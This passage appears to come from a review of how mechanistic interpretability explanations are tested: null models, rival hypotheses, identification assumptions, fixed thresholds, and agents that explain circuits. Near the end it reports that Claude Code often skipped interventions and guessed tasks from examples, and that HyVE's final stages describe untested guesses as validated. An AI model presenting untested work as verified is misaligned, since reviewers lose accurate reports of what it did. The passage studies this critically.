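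Patching also showed that the model stores its result as the position of the larger number, not the number's value. When the researchers copied activations from a prompt with 60 and 10 into one with 3 and 10, the model answered 3, which was in the same position as 60.

A network can also use different parts of one shape for different purposes. Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, trained a small network to report the largest number so far in a sequence. They separated the main direction of variation, along which values increase with the number, from the rest of the representation. Copying the main direction from a larger number made the network keep treating the edited number as the largest in 40% of the relevant positions, but changed the number it named in under 1%. Copying the rest changed the named number in 92%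 of cases and the ordering in under 3%.

A linear probe could read the numbers from this network almost perfectly, but the direction it used was only weakly related to the direction that controlled the ordering.

### A direct test of the helix and the heuristics

The main figures for the two accounts of addition are not comparable, because 91% is a share of classified neurons and 75% is a share of performance retained. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, but with different problems and different interventions. No published study seems to test both accounts under the same conditions.

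Such a study could replace the activity of one set of important neurons in GPT-J with each account's predictions. For a fair comparison, both sets of predictions would need the same number of adjustable values, fitted on half of the problems and tested on the rest. The test should include sums that GPT-J gets wrong (about 1,950 of the 10,000), since an explanation should predict those answers too.

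Some neurons would be especially useful for testing these accounts. Nikankin and colleagues show one in Llama3-8B that responds to subtractions with answers between 150 and 180. A formula whose longest period is 100 predicts a similar response between 50 and 80, apart from the effect of its linear term. Another experiment could replace the answer's helix in a middle layer with the helix for a different number. The output should change completely if later layers only read the helix, but only partly if many neurons support the answer independently. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circles had to be enlarged tenfold, which hints at a partial change, but this evidence comes from one model and mostly from calendar and clock questions.

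The closest existing comparison concerns quantities with units, such as lengths or weights. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, published in June 2026, scores several explanations, including the exact rule for comparing quantities, on how well they predict a model's answers and match the model under interventions. The results favour heuristics that treat the number and unit separately, but the paper notes that the tests do not rule out exact computation and that one model may use both.

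## What the cases share and what they require of research

In each of the eight cases, researchers had an explanation of a network's behaviour and at least one alternative. The table shows which test, if any, distinguished them and which questions remained open.

| Case | Explanation | Alternative | What separated them, or failed to | Still unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with two pathways | Node A carries the input to the output | Node B does, or both do | Ordinary outputs failed; setting A or B to 1 left only the circuit with both | How to find such interventions in a large network |
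| Probes and sparse features | Training produced the information or features found | A random network would yield them too | Random copies of BERT matched it on sentiment but not, in the middle layers, on parts of speech | Whether the network uses the information |
| Indirect objects in GPT-2 | A circuit of 26 heads supplies the name | Random circuits, or a smaller one | It easily beat random circuits; faithfulness could not separate it from one with 13 heads | Which heads belong, and what causes GPT-2's errors |
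| Small networks that compute XOR | One circuit or formula | Every other candidate | Correct outputs left about 45,500 interpretations of one network; swaps left 159 placements of two formulas | Whether different circuits in a language model do the same work |
| Price checking in Alpaca | The model compares the price with each limit | It uses the midpoint, or treats the limits as one item | Swaps favoured the limits, but in other experiments flexible maps matched even random networks | Which alignment maps to allow |
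| Group multiplication | The network uses vectors that the group permutes | It multiplies matrices, or tests cosets | Interventions failed; accuracy proofs favoured the vectors in about half the networks | How the other networks work |
| Paired items | The model looks up an item by position | It uses the word, or a pointer | Lists on which each account predicted a different answer showed that all three contribute | Which mechanism matters when they agree |
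| Calendar sums in Llama | The model rotates around a circle of months | It adds in base 10, then converts | Copying the result into an addition prompt produced 14, not a month | Whether ordinary addition uses rotation, heuristics or both |

### Rejecting a null model and choosing between rivals

A researcher can compare a network with random copies without knowing how the network works, because she only has to scramble the weights and repeat the analysis. But she learns fairly little from the comparison. The test on parts of speech showed that training had added something to BERT's middle layers, but not what it was or whether BERT needed it.

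Researchers can only compare hypotheses they have thought of. Earlier studies of paired items found little sign of the word and pointer mechanisms, partly because nobody had built lists on which those mechanisms would predict something different. Even the best of the hypotheses compared may be incomplete. In later tests of paired items, every model gave some answers after patching that fitted none of the three hypotheses.

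Neither kind of test can replace the other. All 75 circuits for the copying task beat every random set of connections, so that comparison did not help choose among them. A researcher who compared algorithms using flexible alignment maps, but never tried a random network, could have mistaken a near-perfect score for a discovery.

Rival hypotheses can also be compatible. The matrix and coset accounts of group multiplication both described individual neurons correctly, and all three mechanisms for paired items operated together. An experiment that could only select one hypothesis could not have shown this. Gur-Arieh and colleagues could detect the mixture because their formula gave each mechanism its own weight, which could be zero.

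### Eight requirements

These results suggest eight requirements for anyone who wants to explain part of a network.

1. State the estimand and the strength of the claim. A study that measures only a probe's accuracy should not claim that BERT uses sentiment. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does not ask every paper to write its queries, admissible explanations and error measure as formulas, but it expects researchers to be able to name them if asked.

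2. Name the alternatives before the test. The months gave Feucht and colleagues a fairer test than the weekdays, which they numbered after seeing the results.

3. Work out what every rival predicts, including the ones you doubt. Stander and colleagues took the effect of replacing ReLU with the absolute value as evidence against the matrix account, but the permuted-vector formula, which also uses a representation's matrices, predicts the same effect.

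4. Choose interventions for which the predictions differ. Copying activations between tasks separated rotation from base-10 addition in Llama, which locating the inputs and the answer could not do. Feucht and colleagues also found that patches from month questions into addition prompts never made the name of a month more likely, which suggests that the copied activations did not yet contain the final answer.

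5. Run the whole method on null models, including any search or tuning. Li and colleagues' score of 98% for English-speaking cities, for example, needs a comparison with a random subspace.

6. Report uncertainty. Researchers usually give interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) as a single number, although they estimate it from a limited set of swaps and often from a search with a random starting point. With 100 swaps and an IIA of 50%, a standard 95% interval extends about 10 percentage points on either side, and that covers only the choice of swaps.

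7. Report every explanation that remains. Since all five of Asiaee's circuits for the indirect-object task passed, an honest summary would say that a few late heads carry the answer, and not present one of the five as the circuit.

8. State the assumptions and the scope. The low score for the midpoint algorithm in Alpaca, for example, counts only against a midpoint stored in the layers and words that the search covered.

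### An audit of causal claims

According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026), researchers seldom meet the last requirement. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for a measured effect to single out the claimed mechanism. In activation patching, for example, researchers assume that the copied activations do not switch on a pathway that is normally inactive.

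One coder examined ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probes. None had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed some assumptions, and four stated none. Eight relied fully or partly on a validation score, such as faithfulness, to support a causal claim without stating what else would have to be true for the claim to hold. The other two were about how such scores can mislead, including the one by Makelov and colleagues on subspace patching.

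Lin and Liu sum up the problem as "validation is not identification". A validation score shows that an explanation agrees with the network on some test. Identification means that the evidence and the stated assumptions together rule out every other explanation. In the two-pathway network, circuits {A} and {B} both have perfect faithfulness, so that score validates {A} without identifying it as the only explanation.

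The first two columns of the table below follow Lin and Liu, and the third adds an example from the cases.

| Usual evidence | Assumption it does not test | Where the assumption failed or is in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Patching changes the output | The patch does not open an idle pathway | The direction that Makelov and colleagues found in one of GPT-2's MLP layers |
| Steering a feature changes behaviour | The autoencoder's features are the network's own | Autoencoders whose random directions could barely move edited facts nearly as well as trained ones |
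| High IIA | The search found a match and did not build one | Flexible maps that matched untrained language models |
| Ablating what a probe found has an effect, or has none | The information is in one place, and the ablation removes all of it | The two-pathway network, where removing either node alone changes nothing |

Their remedy is a disclosure rule with five parts. A paper should state in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim or only reports an association. If the claim is causal, the abstract should name the strategy that supports it. The main text should have a numbered list of assumptions, with reasons and evidence for each. For each core assumption, the researchers should run a test, analyse how the results would change without it, or state what finding would count against it. Finally, the paper should discuss what would happen to its conclusions if the main assumptions failed.

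Lin and Liu list three assumptions for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2: that the circuit contains every pathway that matters for the task, that patching does not activate parallel pathways, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. The independence test by Shi and colleagues gives reason to doubt the first, and Zhang and colleagues' work on GPT-2's mistakes gives reason to doubt the third. If the original paper had listed these assumptions, other researchers would have known what to check first.

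The audit's numbers are weaker than its argument. Lin and Liu picked the ten papers deliberately, so the counts can't show how common the problem is. Two people also coded 30 papers for them and again found none with a section on assumptions, but the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, research area, venue and year. Coders can't tell from an abstract whether a paper has such a section, so this result adds almost no evidence to the first.

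The two coders also disagreed often. Cohen's kappa was 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 on whether it used a validation score in their place. Either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers counted as using a score this way, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements. When another person recoded the 30 papers, kappa between the new and earlier codes for disclosure was only 0.08. Lin and Liu take the disagreement as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but an unclear coding scheme would produce the same result.

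Their finding that none of the ten papers contained a falsifiability test is also hard to accept as it stands. Wang and colleagues searched for the removals that would most separate their circuit from GPT-2, and found some that made the two behave very differently. The Alpaca study tried four algorithms, two of which did clearly worse than the others. The coding of the papers may have included only tests of the identification assumptions, a much narrower standard. None of this undermines the rule, because readers need to know a claim's assumptions however many papers leave them out.

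### From causal relevance to causal role

In November 2026, Hu and colleagues proposed five principles that overlap with these requirements. Researchers should treat their choice of object, such as a neuron or a circuit, as a hypothesis. They should check that the network uses the information they find, work out what operation each part performs, and establish how the parts depend on one another. They should then look for what stays the same across networks and conditions. A preliminary principle, numbered zero, is that all these inferences depend on how the researchers took their measurements.

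The third principle goes furthest beyond common practice. A component is causally relevant to a behaviour if changing it changes the behaviour, while its causal role is the operation it performs. The attention heads that Campregher and colleagues studied were clearly relevant to giving true answers, but a changed prompt was needed to show that their role was probably to suppress copying in general, not only the copying of falsehoods.

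Hu and colleagues recommend testing a proposed role by predicting where and when an effect should appear, which later quantities should change, and which should stay nearly the same. Predictions about what should stay the same are easy to neglect. Many interventions damage a network generally, and the resulting drop in performance is consistent with almost any role, but few accounts predict that one quantity will change while a related one will not.

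They illustrate their fourth principle, on how parts depend on one another, with a mouse experiment that resembles the two-pathway network. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons in both halves of a motor area show activity that predicts the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity pattern soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the pattern did not recover before the waiting period ended. Apparently, either half could maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which the experimenters could not have established by silencing only one half.

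Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretability could help evaluate AI models, but only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if some test could in principle prove it wrong.

Falsifiability is a weaker requirement than it sounds. For choosing between explanations, a test that could refute one without refuting the other is more useful than a test that could only refute one of them. "Ablating this head will lower accuracy" is falsifiable, but a drop in accuracy would show only that the head is causally relevant, since many roles for the head predict the same drop. Both of the algorithms for adding three digits were falsifiable too, and both survived every swap between inputs that differed only in b.

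Lee and colleagues come close to this position with an imagined example. A translation model renders "the doctor" with the Spanish masculine article, and one neuron controls that choice. In the model's training data, every doctor is male and every male person is a doctor. The neuron might respond to the profession, which would be a bias, or to the person being male, which would not. Both readings fit the training data equally well, and repeating the study would not change that. They predict different activity for a female doctor or a male teacher, and Lee and colleagues conclude that only such predictions can decide between the two readings.

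They also rate sparse autoencoders, probes, attention maps and concept bottleneck models, which make predictions through concepts that experts have labelled, against their three standards. None of these four families of methods meets all three. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and several are "maybe". A method's rating is also a poor guide to the quality of a particular study, since researchers can draw careful or careless conclusions from the same probe.

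### Thresholds fixed in advance

A claim is harder to refute if the researcher can relax the standard after seeing the results. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tried to prevent this by setting four numerical thresholds before the analysis. The network, a two-layer transformer with 104,448 parameters, checks sequences of brackets. The proposed explanation was an algorithm that tracks how many brackets are open and whether each closing bracket matches.

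| What McCann compared | Threshold | Result on the main network | Results on four networks with other random seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs (average divergence) | Below 0.0001 | 0.000174 | 0.00002 to 0.00019; three of four passed |
| Weights (largest mean squared difference) | Below 0.001 | 0 | 0.26 to 0.30 |
| Predicted and measured effects of patching (correlation) | Above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
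| Predicted and measured effects of ablation (correlation) | Above 0.99 | 0.9997 | The same measurement as for patching |

The first result had a divergence of 0.000174, which was 1.74 times the threshold. McCann reported it as a near miss and traced most of the divergence to the network's uncertainty about depth. Without a threshold, a divergence that small would probably have been considered excellent agreement.

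McCann points out that the other three results on the main network, all apparent successes, could not have failed. The detailed version of the explanation was the trained network itself with labels on its parts, so its weights matched perfectly. The patching prediction originally came from a gradient-based approximation, which did badly, with correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 across five networks. McCann kept the same threshold but replaced the approximation with a method that is mathematically guaranteed to reproduce the measured effect, which made the test trivial.

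The researcher must therefore fix in advance both a number and how she will measure it, and check that a wrong explanation would miss it. McCann did check this for the outputs, with a copy of the network damaged so that it confused neighbouring depths. The copy's divergence was 977 times that of the real network. The thresholds also proved more useful on the other four networks, where the explanation could fail. It predicted most of their outputs well but not the effects of removing their parts.

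### Cost, exploration and usefulness

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that this kind of testing need not take too much computation on large models, because several kinds of null model, such as rotated activations or shuffled labels, need no new training of the network and at most one extra run on the data. A test needs only about 20 null results, and researchers can estimate uncertainty by resampling activations they have already stored.

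That answer is right for probes but too optimistic for sparse autoencoders, which take much longer to retrain. The amount of work also depends on the claim, since showing that a circuit works takes much less than showing that no smaller circuit would. A researcher with limited resources can make the first claim without the second.

Interventions that discriminate between hypotheses often require no extra runs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had to think about which lists to patch between, but they would have needed just as many runs with badly chosen lists, on which all three hypotheses predicted the same answer.

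Another objection is that strict testing would stifle exploration. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses. But a single paper often both explores and tests, and presents a pattern as confirmed by the data in which the researchers first noticed it. Testing on new data solves this problem. McCann's explanation failed on the other networks, which suggested that separately trained networks hold similar information in rotated coordinates. McCann then tested this idea on nine separately trained Pythia models that had not been used to form it.

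A third view is that an explanation only has to be useful. If editing a feature reliably fixes a model's behaviour, an engineer may not care whether the feature is real. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a similarly practical view but notes that a test of usefulness can also mislead if it has no null model or error bars. For example, the trained autoencoders' success at editing facts looked much less impressive when compared with the success of the partly random ones.

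A method that works in one setting may also fail in another. Lee and colleagues cite one case in which boosting a model's features for regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, improved its code, and another in which a feature for refusing requests, found in chat data, did not generalise to ordinary web text. An engineer who stays within the tested setting does not need a theory of the mechanism, as long as she compares the edit with simple alternatives and claims only that it works there. Lin and Liu agree, and apply their rule only to papers that make causal claims.

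They also consider the danger that researchers would fill in a section on assumptions as a formality. They suggest that reviewers look for assumptions that could be false and results that would count against those assumptions. That would help, but reviewers would need time and expertise to judge whether the researchers had put their claims at real risk.

### Agents that propose and test explanations

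Some of this work no longer needs a person at every step. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (June 2026), Khan, Kohli and colleagues tested language models that can write and run code and act on the results. These agents had to explain 163 components in 84 small transformers. Earlier researchers had trained the transformers to follow known programs, so Khan and colleagues could check the agents' answers.

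Their system, HyVE, examines one component at a time. The agent observes the component's activity, proposes a role for it, and plans an intervention, stating the result it expects. It then runs the intervention and decides whether the result supports or refutes the hypothesis. Its instructions are to choose "refute" if the result is ambiguous.

After a refutation, the agent records which part of the hypothesis was wrong, and the next hypothesis must take this into account. The agent gets three attempts. If none succeeds, HyVE keeps the last hypothesis as a tentative explanation.

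In a good example of this process, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 studied an attention head in Llama-3-8B involved in adding three numbers. The head attended mostly to the third number, so the agent proposed that it was the main carrier of that number and predicted that ablating it would sharply reduce accuracy. When accuracy did not fall, the agent proposed that the head was a backup for two others. It then ablated all three together, which reduced accuracy much further than ablating the other two alone.

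The researchers' own measurements agree. With the other two heads gone, removing this one cut accuracy from 41% to 12%. The agent formed the revised hypothesis after seeing the first result, but then tested it with a new intervention that could have disproved it. The two-pathway network requires the same kind of joint ablation.

The table gives results for the four models Khan and colleagues used to run HyVE. Two human judges scored a sample of the test plans from 0 to 2 for how well each would test its hypothesis.

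| Model | Correctly described the network's task | Same, without the testing stage | Quality of test plans | Code that ran without error | Estimated cost for all 84 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 60% | 1.71 | 52% | $77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 65% | 1.24 | 93% | $148 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 69% | 1.41 | 80% | $34 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 25% | 24% | 0.71 | 62% | About 10 hours on a graphics processor |

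The first three models nearly always based their hypotheses on what they had observed, but they had more trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but almost half of its code failed. Newer models may well write more reliable code, which would leave test design as the main problem.

A test can show that a component matters without showing what it computes. In one case, a small transformer had to report what fraction of the symbols so far were "x". One of its heads averages over all earlier positions equally, but the agent decided that the head attends mainly to the x's. It planned to replace the head's output with an average value and see whether the answers got worse. Both explanations predict that they should. A better test would block the head's attention to every symbol except the x's. If the head averages equally, its output should then correspond to a fraction of 1, whereas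 the output of a head that already attends mainly to the x's should hardly change.

A correct answer does not show that an agent tested anything. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the networks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed steps. Claude Code described the networks' tasks correctly as often as HyVE did with the same language model, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the other four it guessed the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network.

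HyVE's treatment of refuted hypotheses has two weaknesses. Repeated attempts make it more likely that a false hypothesis will pass. If each false hypothesis had a 20% chance of passing a weak test, the chance that at least one of three would pass would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. HyVE also sends the tentative explanations to its final stages, where the published instructions describe every component as validated. An untested guess could then appear in the summary beside a well-supported finding.

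Khan and colleagues recommend keeping incomplete and failed experiments visible to the people who review an agent's work. The record should also include the number of attempts and the hypotheses the agent rejected, so that reviewers can correct for repeated testing and see which rival hypotheses it never considered.
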